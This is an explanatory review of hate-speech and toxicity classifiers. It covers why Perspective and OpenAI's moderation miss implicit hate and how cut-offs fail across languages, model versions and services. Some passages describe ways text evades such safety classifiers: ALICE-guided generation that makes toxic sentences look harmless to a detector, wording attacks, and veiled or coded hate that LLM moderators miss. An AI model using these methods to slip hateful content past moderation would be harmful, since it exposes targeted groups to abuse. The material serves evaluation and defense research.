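In the services' defense, people may not be able to judge such posts from the text alone either. The annotators' disagreements support this. On whether to report a text by a member of the group, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was between 0.17 and 0.20 for all three slurs. Two women read the same tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" in opposite ways, because one connected it with Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word and saw it as belonging more to gay men who are not trans.

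However, alpha can be low even when people mostly agree. If nearly everyone wants to report nearly every use of the n-word by an outsider, the agreement expected by chance is already high, and a few dissenting votes can push alpha to zero or below. This may be why alpha was −0.06 for that question.

When members of the group are split on a text, a middling score is right, and it would be unfair to count every mismatch with the majority as an error by Perspective. But disagreement doesn't explain why Perspective scored the text too high in all three cases with the largest gaps for the n-word, assuming a Black author. It doesn't excuse the HateCheck results either, because ten annotators agreed almost perfectly on those sentences (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93) and could tell from the text alone that the counter-speech and negated hate Perspective nearly always flagged were harmless.

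Knowing the speaker would help with some of the remaining cases. Chance and colleagues found that learning the writer's identity was more likely to change annotators' decisions when a slur expressed pride, and made little difference when they considered the text derogatory. With so few texts, these results were not statistically significant. Mozilla's *AI trained to identify hate speech*, quoting the news site Vox, reports that moderators who knew more about who had written a tweet were less likely to label it as potentially offensive, and that racial bias against tweets associated with Black speech fell by 11 percent, a useful improvement that still leaves most of the bias in place.

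Adjusting scores to the speaker could seriously harm users' privacy. The service would have to ask users for their race and sexuality or guess them from their posts, and a record of who is gay is dangerous in a country that punishes homosexuality. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting users' identities, even to improve moderation, because it would support surveillance. Identity information can also be used against the people it is meant to protect. One person Chance and colleagues interviewed reported losing a Facebook Marketplace account because the word "trans" was in their bio. Users could also lie about belonging to a group, and members of a group sometimes abuse one another with the same slurs.

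Flagging fewer slurs also harms some users. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), who study how AI moderation suppresses speech, acknowledge the concern that too little moderation can expose marginalized users to hate and drive them off a platform. Chance and Chang suggest sending posts whose meaning depends on the speaker to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically. Reviewers who see only the flagged sentence would lack the same context the classifier lacks, so a site should also show them the thread and whatever information the author has chosen to make public.

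## Why do they miss hate that uses no slurs?

Perspective and OpenAI's older moderation model often miss hate without slurs because each word is ordinary and only the whole sentence is hostile. In 2024 tests for the *Lost in Moderation* audit, Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful texts in a collection of such sentences. A lower cut-off would have caught some, but many scored below harmless sentences.

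### Hostile meaning in ordinary words

Implicit hate attacks a group through stereotype, irony or coded reference instead of slurs or threats. Someone might write that a racial group was bred for sports and entertainment but not much else, or say of a religious minority, "How generous of them to let their wives out today." The writer may not name the group. Hartmann and colleagues give the example of a sentence that ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, which is plainly racist but contains neither a slur nor the name of a race.

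Slurs and threats are easy for a classifier to learn because most training texts that contain them are abusive. Words like "bred", "sports" and "entertainment" occur mostly in harmless texts, so a model has to learn what they mean together, which takes many more examples.

Hate without slurs is scarce in training data. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen et al., 2022) points out that researchers often collect hateful posts by searching for keywords, which misses most hate of this kind. OpenAI's active learning also tends to overlook hate that the current model doesn't recognize.

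*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) reports an experiment on AutoMod, the moderation filter of the streaming platform Twitch. Researchers took 110 offensive posts without slurs that AutoMod had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs for the same groups. They concluded that AutoMod relies on slurs to identify hate and handles context poorly.

Perspective can also flag harmless text that contains strong language. In *HateBench* (2025), a test on machine-written text, it correctly classified 81.5 percent of the harmless samples written by GPT-3.5 but only 46.3 percent of those written by GPT-4. Of the harmless GPT-4 samples, 53 percent contained profanity, compared with 17 percent for GPT-3.5. Profanity alone may not explain the drop, since Perspective classified the harmless swearing in HateCheck almost perfectly.

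### Two collections of implicit hate

Of the audit's two datasets of implicit hate, ToxiGen is mostly machine-written, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) consists of real posts.

To make the ToxiGen dataset, Hartvigsen and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 write 274,186 sentences about 13 minority groups. For each group they gathered 20 to 50 example sentences, with harmless ones from blogs and news articles and toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. They showed GPT-3 some of these, added its best outputs to the examples and repeated the process. GPT-3 then wrote new sentences in the same style. About half of the sentences for each group were meant to be toxic, so a classifier can't do well by relying on the group's name. Only 1.8 percent of the sentences contain a word from a standard list of profanities.

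About 5 percent of ToxiGen comes from a method called ALICE, which sets GPT-3 against an existing hate detector. As GPT-3 writes, ALICE ranks each possible next word by

0.5 × log P(word) + 0.5 × log P(wrong label),

where the first probability comes from GPT-3 and the second from the detector. When the sentence is supposed to be toxic, the second term favors words that make it look harmless to the detector. When it is supposed to be harmless, the term favors words that make it look toxic. The result still reads naturally but is harder to classify.

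SBIC has 44,671 social media posts, annotated with the group each one targets and what it implies about that group. Hartvigsen and colleagues found no explicit words in 71.5 percent of them, so a post that a classifier misses may still contain a slur. Group names are also a strong clue to toxicity in SBIC. For example, over 93 percent of its mentions of Jewish people are in toxic posts. ToxiGen avoids this problem, but SBIC has the advantage of posts that people wrote for other people to read.

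### The audit's results

Hartmann and colleagues sent 7,800 ToxiGen sentences and 33,000 SBIC posts to the services, using the same method as for explicit hate. The OpenAI results are for a model older than omni-moderation.

| Dataset | Service | ROC AUC | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | Perspective | 0.829 | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| ToxiGen | OpenAI | 0.872 | Figures conflict | Figures conflict |
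| SBIC | Perspective | 0.739 | 21.8% | 55.0% |
| SBIC | OpenAI | 0.811 | 9.0% | 53.4% |

On the audit's two explicit datasets, Perspective had missed only about 21 percent.

The audit reports that OpenAI's model flagged 5.6 percent of harmless ToxiGen sentences and missed 33.2 percent of hateful ones. On a balanced set, those rates imply an accuracy of 1 − (0.056 + 0.332) / 2, or about 81 percent, but the reported accuracy is 70.3 percent. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024), an earlier version of the audit, gives rates of 33.2 and 56.0 percent, which don't match that accuracy either.

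A false positive rate of 3.3 percent and a miss rate of 56.0 percent would give both the accuracy and the F1 in the two papers, so the most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point. If so, OpenAI's older model missed more than half of the hateful sentences. The ROC AUC of 0.872 is the safer figure, and by that measure OpenAI's model ranked the sentences better than Perspective did.

Perspective's results on ToxiGen also varied more between target groups than OpenAI's did. Perspective's pinned ROC AUC was 0.72 for sentences about Latinx people, 0.73 for LGBTQIA+ people and 0.75 for Black people, but 0.90 for women. OpenAI's model ranged from 0.82 for women to 0.93 for disabled people. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services miss implicit hate against LGBTQIA+ people in particular. On ToxiGen, that conclusion fits Perspective better than OpenAI's model, which scored 0.86 for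 that group, about the same as for most others.

### High cut-offs and poor rankings

A service can miss a hateful text because the cut-off is too high or because the text scores lower than some harmless texts. Suppose a harmless sentence about immigrants scores 0.20, one hateful stereotype scores 0.35 and a second scores 0.08. A cut-off of 0.5 misses both. Lowering it to 0.3 catches the first stereotype without flagging the harmless sentence, but any cut-off low enough to catch the second also flags the harmless sentence.

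On ToxiGen, Perspective's cut-off was clearly part of the problem. It flagged only 1.2 percent of harmless sentences, so there was room to lower the cut-off. A simple model gives an idea of how much this would help. If the scores, suitably rescaled, follow a bell curve for each class, then recall r depends on the false positive rate f as

r = Φ(1.25 + 0.86 × Φ⁻¹(f)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The two constants make the curve match both Perspective's ROC AUC and its measured error rates. Only the first row below is a measurement.

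| Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences caught | Hateful sentences missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 25% | 75% |
| 5% | 44% | 56% |
| 10% | 56% | 44% |
| 20% | 70% | 30% |
| 30% | 79% | 21% |

A cut-off that flagged 10 percent of harmless sentences would thus catch 56 percent of the hateful ones. To miss as few hateful texts as it did on the explicit datasets, Perspective would have to flag about 30 percent of the harmless sentences. Even flagging 10 percent would lower precision from about 52 to 23 percent on a forum where 5 percent of posts are hateful.

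On SBIC, the bigger problem is how Perspective ranks posts. Of 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless posts, it would flag 450 of the hateful ones and 218 of the harmless ones. That is already too many harmless posts, and a lower cut-off would flag even more. Profanity in harmless posts may be part of the reason, because many SBIC posts contain explicit words.

Amazon's service did much better at its own cut-off, missing 25.1 percent of the hateful SBIC posts and flagging 12.9 percent of the harmless ones. This suggests that software can detect much of the hate in SBIC. But the audit reports a ROC AUC of only 0.727 for Amazon, and error rates like these normally imply at least 0.81, so one of the figures may be wrong.

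### Causes of the misses

Two of the auditors sorted a random 5 percent of the misses from ToxiGen and HateXplain (1,086 in all) by cause, as they had done with the false positives. The table gives the main causes as shares of each service's misses.

| Cause | Perspective | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit wording, such as jokes and sarcasm | 24% | 19% |
| Hate that resembles a neutral description | 20% | 15% |
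| Positive words | 8% | 6% |
| Paraphrased target | 8% | 12% |
| Negation | 2% | 4% |
| Auditors unsure | 12% | 18% |
| Not hateful, in the auditors' view | 11% | 12% |

Implicit hate may account for more than the fifth to a quarter of misses attributed to implicit wording, because hateful texts that read like descriptions, use kind words or paraphrase their target can also lack slurs. Together with implicit wording, these causes account for 60 percent of Perspective's misses and 52 percent of OpenAI's. The boundaries between the causes are blurry, and agreement between the two auditors was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59).

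"Lucky" was among the words that most lowered both services' scores on ToxiGen, along with "protect" and "greatest" for Perspective and "health" and "natural" for OpenAI. A sentence such as "They are lucky we put up with them" is contemptuous, but people mostly use "lucky" in friendly sentences, so a model that adds up the associations of single words will score it too low.

Writers can refer to a group by a description or a new nickname instead of its usual name. The classifiers rely on group names, which raises the score of "I am a gay man" and leaves a hateful sentence with a low score when the name is missing. Further training can teach a model a particular nickname, but only after people have started using it.

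Some group names may even lower the score, as the audit's word-swap test suggested for Latinx people. Words that contributed to misses on HateXplain included "Latin" and "asian". Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few hateful texts about these groups. Altered spellings can also hide hate from a classifier, but they mostly disguise explicit words.

### Antisemitism and covert toxicity

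Antisemitism often relies on background knowledge. A comment that a few banking families decide who wins elections may be antisemitic without mentioning Jews, but a reader who doesn't know the conspiracy theory may see only a complaint about bankers. Perspective performed poorly in Mihaljević and Steffen's 2022 study, *How toxic is antisemitism?*, and this may be part of the reason. According to Hartmann and colleagues, implicit antisemitism was one of Perspective's main difficulties in that study.

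Jigsaw's own tests had similar results. Lees and colleagues tested their new multilingual model on covert toxicity, which is subtle hostility such as microaggressions (small everyday slights against a group). Even after further training for this task, the model's ROC AUC was only 0.604, or 0.607 for a larger version, compared with 0.977 for both on ordinary English comments. This means it scored a covertly toxic text above a harmless one only about six times in ten, while random guessing would do so five times in ten. The other models did no better, with AUCs between 0.520 and 0.607.

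Lees and colleagues call their result very competitive, and it is, but mainly because the competing results were weak. The labels may also limit what any model can achieve, because people often disagree about whether a remark is a slight. The English version of Perspective ran on a different model at the time, so the figure doesn't measure the live English service. It still shows that further training on the right kind of example is not always enough.

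Extra training worked much better for hate expressed with emoji. After this training, the larger model correctly classified 90.8 percent of the 3,930 statements in the HatemojiCheck test set. A model can learn to associate an emoji with hate, as it does with a slur, but covert toxicity has no such visible marker.

Hartvigsen and colleagues had more success training detectors for implicit hate. After they trained HateBERT, an open-source hate detector, on ToxiGen, its ROC AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.71 on SBIC and from 0.57 to 0.96 on ToxiGen's own test sentences. The much larger gain on ToxiGen suggests that HateBERT learned GPT-3's style as well as what makes a sentence hateful, so a high score on ToxiGen is weak evidence that a detector will find implicit hate elsewhere.

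### Doubts about ToxiGen's labels

Many ToxiGen sentences have labels that no person checked. A sentence that GPT-3 generated from toxic examples is labeled toxic, even if it is harmless. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), which relabels several hate speech datasets, calls these labels "particularly noisy".

Hartvigsen and colleagues' own checks support the objection. For 125 sets of examples, they had GPT-3 write one sentence with ALICE and one without, and asked people to rate them. People agreed with the toxic label for 67.7 percent of the sentences written without ALICE but only 40.3 percent of those written with it. ALICE had often made the sentences milder, not just harder to detect. People agreed with the harmless labels much more often, at 95.2 and 92.1 percent respectively.

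The objection is weaker against the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, which used only sentences that people had labeled and on which all annotators agreed. The auditors still considered 11 percent of Perspective's sampled misses not hateful. If the same share applies to ToxiGen, and all the sentences Perspective caught there were hateful, correcting the labels lowers Perspective's miss rate on ToxiGen from 75 to 73 percent. If the 12 percent they were unsure about were also not hateful, the rate would be 70 percent. The true rate may be somewhat lower still, because the auditors disagreed with ToxiGen's labels more often than with HateXplain's.

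The sentences GPT-3 wrote for ToxiGen may also differ from what people post, though a majority of raters took about 90 percent of a sample for human writing. The high miss rates on SBIC, which contains real posts, are better evidence that the problem is not an artifact of GPT-3.

### Omni-moderation and general language models

There seems to be no published test of omni-moderation on implicit hate. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* found it harder to fool than its predecessor with most attacks that alter a text's wording, but resisting such attacks is a different skill from recognizing a stereotype. Because omni-moderation is based on GPT-4o, it could well be better at inferring what a sentence implies than the small GPT model OpenAI described in 2022.

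Tests of general language models give some idea of what to expect. In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) tested 12 models on hateful conclusions disguised as reasonable arguments. They started from 4,745 hateful posts, both explicit and implicit, and worked backwards from each conclusion. If the conclusion was that a group should be expelled, a hidden premise might be that the group harms the community. The finished text gave only two statements that lead to this premise, such as "Groups that increase crime harm the community" and a claim that the group increases crime in the town, so the reader had to infer both the premise and the conclusion.

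Su and colleagues then made two harder versions. One replaced the group's name with a coded reference. The other turned the argument into a social media post with disclaimers and insinuations, again without naming the group. The table gives the share of texts that each model recognized as hateful.

| Model | Original posts | Arguments | Coded group names | Veiled posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
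| Gemma 3 (4B) | 97.4% | 73.5% | 56.8% | 42.0% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 82.2% | 61.1% | 37.0% | 10.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 71.2% | 16.5% | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| Average of all 12 | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |

GPT-5-mini and Gemma are general language models, while ShieldGemma and Llama Guard are built for moderation. The specialized models did worse here, but they are also smaller, so specialization may not be the reason. The main test contained no harmless texts, so a model that labeled everything hateful would have scored 100 percent. Gemma may have scored high partly because it flags text readily.

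The most veiled texts were hard for people too. Three trained annotators checked a sample, and a majority of them could infer the hostile conclusion from only 64 percent of these texts, compared with 85 percent of the plain arguments. GPT-5-mini's score of 49.8 percent is less of a failure by that standard, and the model is no longer among OpenAI's newest.

Su and colleagues also gave three models the hidden premise along with the text. Qwen3-4B then recognized 92.4 percent of the veiled posts, up from 23.0 percent. The researchers conclude that the models can recognize hostility but fail to reconstruct the argument. This is plausible, but a premise such as "this group harms our community" is openly hostile, so adding it also makes the text much easier to classify.

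On tweets written by people, asking a language model whether a tweet was hateful worked no better than using a trained classifier. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) used Latent Hatred, a set of about 22,000 tweets, almost 97 percent of which contain no explicit words. The language model's F1, averaged over hateful and harmless tweets, was 0.70, and the classifier's was 0.72. The best result, 0.75, came from giving the classifier background information that a language model had written about each tweet.

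## Can a cut-off be carried over to another language, model version or service?

The same text can score very differently in another language, on a retrained model or at another service, so a cut-off rarely has the same effect when a user carries it over. Perspective scored German tweets much higher than their English translations, and changes to its model halved the number of sentences above 0.5 in a widely used test set. OpenAI's endpoint has no toxicity score, so a site that leaves Perspective for OpenAI has to choose a new category as well as a new cut-off.

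### German tweets and their English translations

For *Toxic Bias* (2025), Nogara, Pierri and colleagues ran 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries through Perspective in September 2022. The median toxicity score was 0.075 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland and 0.023 in the other countries.

To test whether people in the German-speaking countries had written ruder tweets, the researchers translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English with Argos Translate and scored both versions in late 2023. The median score was 0.132 for the German tweets and 0.012 for the translations. In a random sample of 10,000, the median difference between a tweet and its translation was 0.085.

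Machine translation into English doesn't seem to lower scores much in general. Italian tweets scored almost the same before and after translation, with a median difference of −0.006. Translation may still tone down insults, which would lower the English scores, but German summaries of Wikipedia articles, which contain few insults, also scored higher than the English summaries.

A site that removed every tweet scoring above 0.7 would have removed ten times more tweets in German than in English translation. Across all the cut-offs that Nogara and colleagues tried, the median increase was 430 percent. These figures are less certain than the gap between the median scores, which reflects ordinary tweets. The number of tweets above 0.7 depends on the few very rude ones, whose wording a translator is most likely to soften.

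Nobody outside Jigsaw knows the cause. Ten scores, each identical to eight decimal places whenever it recurred, made up more than 10 percent of all scores for tweets from the German-speaking countries, while scores elsewhere varied smoothly. Swedish also uses letters such as "ä" and "ö" but showed no such pattern, so those letters are not the cause. The repeated scores may come from the isotonic regression Jigsaw used to adjust its scores, because that method gives whole groups of comments a single value. A curve fitted to only a few German comments would have wide steps and so produce many identical scores. This is a guess, and it explains the repeated scores better than the high median.

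A site with comments in English and German could translate a sample of the German comments into English, count how many translations score above its English cut-off, and choose the German cut-off that flags the same number of the originals. If the translations are good, the site is then equally strict in both languages, but it may still misjudge many comments in each. In the 2024 test on German newspaper comments, a cut-off of 0.7 already missed most of the hateful comments, and raising it to match English would have missed even more.

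The gap also matters to researchers who compare countries. One study that Nogara and colleagues review classified YouTube comments as ethnic insults if their identity attack score was above 0.9. It found that 2.7 percent of the French comments, 5.4 percent of the German and 6.3 percent of the British met this threshold. The comparison assumes that 0.9 is equally strict in all three languages. Nogara and colleagues tested only the toxicity score, so the German figure may be sound.

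### A Hindi insult in an English sentence

Perspective had a different problem with words it didn't know. Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, give these toxicity scores for pairs of English sentences:

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| A Hindi insult, followed by "let it go!" | 0.10 |
| The English equivalent, followed by "let it go!" | 0.97 |
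| "You are a Tamilian!" | 0.74 |
| "You are a Californian!" | 0.17 |

A lower cut-off can't fix this, because the model ranks the sentences in the wrong order. Any cut-off low enough to catch the Hindi insult would also flag "You are a Californian!", and a cut-off of 0.7 already flags the harmless remark about someone from Tamil Nadu. In German, by contrast, the main problem seems to be that scores are generally too high, which a separate cut-off could partly correct.

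The researchers also looked for such words systematically in 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. For each country, they picked out words that were unusually common in the tweets Perspective scored as toxic. They then put each word in place of "person" in 33 template sentences, such as "I am going to the movies with a person", and recorded how the scores changed. "Muslim" and "feminist" raised the scores, while "Congi", a slur for supporters of India's Congress Party, hardly changed them.

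Ghosh and colleagues then asked 25 people in each country how offensive the words were. Indian raters saw no significant difference between the group of words that included "muslim" and the group that left the scores almost unchanged. Nigerian raters found the first group more offensive, so outsiders can't always tell which of a model's reactions are mistakes.

The insult's score of 0.10 predates the multilingual model that Lees and colleagues describe, which Jigsaw introduced for Hindi and Hinglish in December 2021. Hartmann and colleagues cite the score in their 2026 survey as if it still applied, but the insult may well score higher now. The only way to check is to query Perspective before it closes.

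### OpenAI's test in 40 languages

When OpenAI released omni-moderation in 2024, it compared the model with its predecessor, text-moderation-007, on an internal test in 40 languages. OpenAI reports an overall improvement of 42 percent, with gains in 98 percent of the languages (39 of the 40). The largest gains were in Telugu (6.4 times), Bengali (5.6 times) and Marathi (4.6 times). The new model did better in nine languages other than English, including Spanish, German and Chinese, than the old one did in English.

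The measure was weighted AUPRC, which cannot exceed 1. If the new model's AUPRC in Telugu was 6.4 times the old model's, the old model scored at most 0.16, so the gain is large partly because the old score was very low. A 6.4-fold gain could be a rise from 0.05 to 0.32 or from 0.15 to 0.96.

Even a high AUPRC in every language would not show that a cut-off carries over, because AUPRC measures only how well the scores rank texts. OpenAI reports neither calibration nor error rates at a given cut-off for individual languages. Its June 2026 document for developers has one sentence about the forty languages, which gives no figures.

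The test also leaves out most of the world's languages and many dialects. *A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model* (2025), which promotes a competing product, points out that OpenAI does not support Moroccan Arabic and did not test it. A good result in standard Arabic would be weak evidence that the endpoint works in Moroccan Arabic, since everyday insults are often local.

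### Scores that change without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly, and users could not choose to stay on an older version. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but said it couldn't announce them all. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of retraining by rescoring old texts.

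They started with RealToxicityPrompts, which used Perspective in 2020 to pick about 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale. It split each sentence into a prompt, which a language model has to continue, and a continuation. In February 2023, 11,676 prompts scored above 0.5, down from 21,744. The paper calls this a fall of 49 percent, although its counts give 46 percent. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to harmless, and only 232 went the other way.

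The complete sentences show what happened at other cut-offs.

| Toxicity score | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | about 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | about 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 and above | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

A cut-off of 0.5 would have flagged half as many sentences in 2023 as in 2020, and a cut-off of 0.75 about a fifth as many. To keep flagging half of the collection, a user would have had to lower the cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.25. Scores for other attributes shifted by different amounts, so no single correction would have worked for all of them. The average change needed to turn the old distribution of scores into the new one was 0.097 for toxicity but 0.189 for threat.

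The way the makers chose the sentences probably explains part of the fall. High scores are rare in ordinary web text, so a sample with 25,000 sentences from the top quarter will include many that the 2020 model scored too high. Almost any later model would score those lower, even if its scores for ordinary text had not changed. But selection can't explain all of the fall, because Wu and Resnick also saw scores drop in May 2022 on social media comments.

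### New rankings for old language models

The changes also affected HELM, a Stanford benchmark that compares language models on many tasks. For its toxicity test, each model continues 1,000 prompts five times, and Perspective scores the continuations. HELM kept those scores as it added new models, so models added at different times could have scores from different versions of Perspective.

In April 2023, about six months after HELM's release, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of all 37 of its models. The share of toxic continuations changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd (first place being the least toxic) as its share fell from 10.7 to 9.0 percent. An Anthropic model dropped five places because its share rose from 9.3 to 9.5 percent. So small a change matters little in itself, and many of the models were so close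 together that their order was never very informative. The least toxic models stayed near the top.

A larger problem arises when researchers compare a new method with published results for older ones. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, only months after its results were published. Its expected maximum toxicity, the average score of the worst of 25 continuations, fell from 0.332 to 0.236, although the text had not changed. A new method scored after such an update to the API would seem to beat UDDIA's published result even if it produced the same sentences.

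### Does retraining make up for it by fixing biases?

Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain. Its first model gave very high scores to harmless sentences about gay and Black people, and nobody should have to keep using it just to keep scores comparable. A model that is never retrained will also miss new slurs.

At least some of the changes seem to have been improvements. Many of the prompts that lost their toxic label when rescored contained words such as "black", "white" or "sex". Scores fell most for foreign names and places and for technical terms such as "Bitcoin", and rose most for prompts that seemed to contain slurs. But Pozzobon and colleagues didn't have people label the prompts, so it is unclear how many of the 10,000 changes were correct.

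A better model still needs a new cut-off. Suppose a forum's moderators can read 200 flagged comments a day, and an update cuts the number scoring above 0.7 from 200 to 100. The remaining flags may be more accurate, but the moderators will miss comments they had time to read. They may also conclude that the forum has become more polite. The need to fix biases justified retraining, but Jigsaw could have avoided these problems by announcing each update and keeping the old version online for a few months.

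### OpenAI's dated version and its "latest" alias

OpenAI lets developers choose between "omni-moderation-latest", which will point to a new model whenever OpenAI releases one, and "omni-moderation-2024-09-26", which OpenAI says keeps performance and behavior consistent. Hartmann and colleagues overlook the dated name when they criticize the endpoint for having a single alias whose underlying model may change, but their criticism applies to developers who use the alias.

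Both names currently refer to the same model, so using the dated one has no disadvantage. Logging the dated name is also useful, because the response may not include it. In the example in OpenAI's guide, the "model" field contains only "omni-moderation-latest".

OpenAI can still withdraw a dated version. According to its *Deprecations* page, the company announced on 28 April 2025 that it would withdraw text-moderation-007, and did so six months later, along with the alias "text-moderation-stable", which pointed to the same model. OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster withdrawal. Six months is long enough to run the old and new versions on the same labeled comments and find a new cut-off. Perspective's users could never make this comparison, because each update replaced the model they were using.

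### Why Perspective's 0.7 has no equivalent at OpenAI

A site moving from Perspective to OpenAI first has to decide which category replaces the attribute it was using.

| Perspective attribute | Closest OpenAI category | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | None | OpenAI has no category for general rudeness |
| Severe toxicity | None | OpenAI has no category for extreme rudeness as such |
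| Insult | harassment | A negative remark about someone may not amount to harassment |
| Profanity | None | OpenAI does not treat swearing as a harm |
| Identity attack | hate | OpenAI limits hate to eight grounds, such as race and religion |
| Threat | harassment/threatening | OpenAI's category requires harassment as well as violence |
| Sexually explicit | sexual | OpenAI looks for content meant to arouse, or to promote sexual services |

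Even where the two services have similar categories, their scores aren't interchangeable, because each company calibrated its scores differently. A Perspective identity attack score of 0.7 and an OpenAI hate score of 0.7 can therefore correspond to very different probabilities that a comment on the same forum is hateful.

Researchers who compare services face the same mismatch. *LionGuard 2* (2025) tested seven moderation systems, including OpenAI's, by mapping their categories to six kinds of harm, ignoring the rest, and using a cut-off of 0.5 for every system. The mapping makes the categories comparable, but the single cut-off favors systems that happen to work well at 0.5 over those that might have done better at another value, such as 0.2.

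### Matching two services on the same comments

A site can look for a new cut-off by scoring the same labeled comments with both services. For example, an imaginary forum bans personal attacks and swearing, and flags comments with a Perspective toxicity score of 0.7 or more. Its moderators label 2,000 random comments and find 150 attacks, 50 comments with swearing that targets nobody, and 1,800 harmless comments.

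| Rule | Attacks caught | Swearing caught | Harmless comments flagged | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective toxicity, 0.7 | 45 | 25 | 30 | 100 |
| OpenAI harassment, 0.7 | 44 | 0 | 8 | 52 |
| OpenAI harassment, 0.4 | 72 | 2 | 26 | 100 |
| OpenAI harassment, 0.35 | 78 | 2 | 30 | 110 |
| OpenAI harassment, 0.2 | 100 | 5 | 75 | 180 |

If the forum kept its cut-off at 0.7, it would catch 44 of the 200 forbidden comments instead of 70. The equivalent cut-off depends on what the forum wants to preserve. A cut-off of 0.4 gives the moderators the same amount to read as before, while 0.35 produces the same number of wrongful flags.

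Neither is necessarily the best choice, because the old cut-off may have been a poor one. If a miss counts twice as much as a wrongful flag, the weighted error total is 290 for Perspective at 0.7, 278 for OpenAI at 0.4, 270 at 0.35 and 265 at 0.2. The forum would do better to choose a cut-off based on how bad each kind of error is than to copy the errors it used to make. If the forum only has unlabeled comments, it can still match the old number of flags, but it won't know how many of them are right.

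Changing the cut-off does not restore Perspective's detection of untargeted swearing. At 0.4, OpenAI's score catches slightly more forbidden comments overall than Perspective did, but only 2 of the 50 with untargeted swearing, of which Perspective caught 25. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2 raises this to 5 and flags another 49 harmless comments. A list of swear words would catch more of these 50 comments. The forum would miss this problem if it compared only the total numbers of forbidden comments caught.

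Any cut-off needs a new sample for a German section or a new model version. Researchers who track toxicity over several years could choose an OpenAI cut-off that gives the same count as Perspective for December 2026, but the two counts may then diverge. If swearing falls in 2027 while personal attacks become more common, Perspective's count might have stayed level, whereas the OpenAI harassment count would rise.

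### Replacements, including models that take a written policy

Jigsaw mentions "various tools" inspired by Perspective in its closing notice but doesn't name any. Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on Jigsaw's public data, probably has the categories closest to Perspective's. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18, and its documentation warns that it scores swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Users can download it and keep the same version indefinitely, but those moving from Perspective still have to find a new cut-off because similar training data do not guarantee similar scores.

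Discourse staff recommend using general language models instead, through the "Triage by Persona" feature in the company's AI plugin. They say the feature can do everything the Perspective plugin did and can also adapt to each community. One user replied on the Discourse forum that Gemini Flash 2.0 was not good enough for their community, and staff suggested a newer version.

Other models, such as ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, are built to apply a policy that the user writes. Gpt-oss-safeguard is separate from the moderation endpoint, and anyone can download its weights. The imaginary forum could write "Flag personal attacks and any swearing, but allow members to quote an insult in order to report it." This solves the problem of the missing category, and the forum can give the same policy to another model later.

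But two models may differ in how strictly they apply the same policy, and one model may be stricter with some texts than with others. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a model of this kind, also tested GPT-5.1 on toxic texts in many languages. In the RTP-LX collection, GPT-5.1 had 97 percent precision but only 45 percent recall on prompts, and 96 percent precision and 93 percent recall on replies. A site should therefore check a policy on every kind of text it moderates. The paper also reports that several models reach high precision by flagging too little in languages other than English.

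Written policies don't remove the language problem either. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test with policies for African languages, reports an F1 of 0.97 for gpt-oss-safeguard in English but warns that such results do not carry over to languages with little training data. Breakdowns by language are therefore more useful than one overall figure. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) gives such breakdowns for a recent model and also tests it on custom policies.

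Hartmann and colleagues object that these models leave the definition of harm to whoever writes the prompt, and that users rarely keep track of prompt versions. A website benefits from choosing its own definition, but this freedom is a problem for research because two studies of "toxicity" may use different policies. Researchers can avoid much of the confusion by publishing the full prompt and the exact model version. The labeled sample, unlike the old cut-off, can also be used to test any future model.

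### When one tool filters and grades

Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers relied on Perspective so heavily that its errors became hard to see. They base this on a survey of 241 papers. They searched three databases, found 768 records and read the relevant passages of 397 papers. The first author sorted the papers by hand, and the team used a language model to check the results. The model's classifications matched the first author's in 97 percent of cases on whether to include a paper, but in only 80 percent on how the paper used Perspective, so the counts for each use are less certain than the total.

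Their main worry is that developers used Perspective both to filter language models' training text and to grade the finished models. Suppose a company collects 10,000 harmless pages about gay life and 10,000 about gardening, and the filter wrongly drops 2,000 of the first and 100 of the second. The model then has fewer examples of how people write about gay life. When Perspective grades its output, harmless sentences on the subject may again score too high. A model that avoids the subject would then get a better grade than one that handles it well. Human labels would reveal this mistake, but the grade alone does not.

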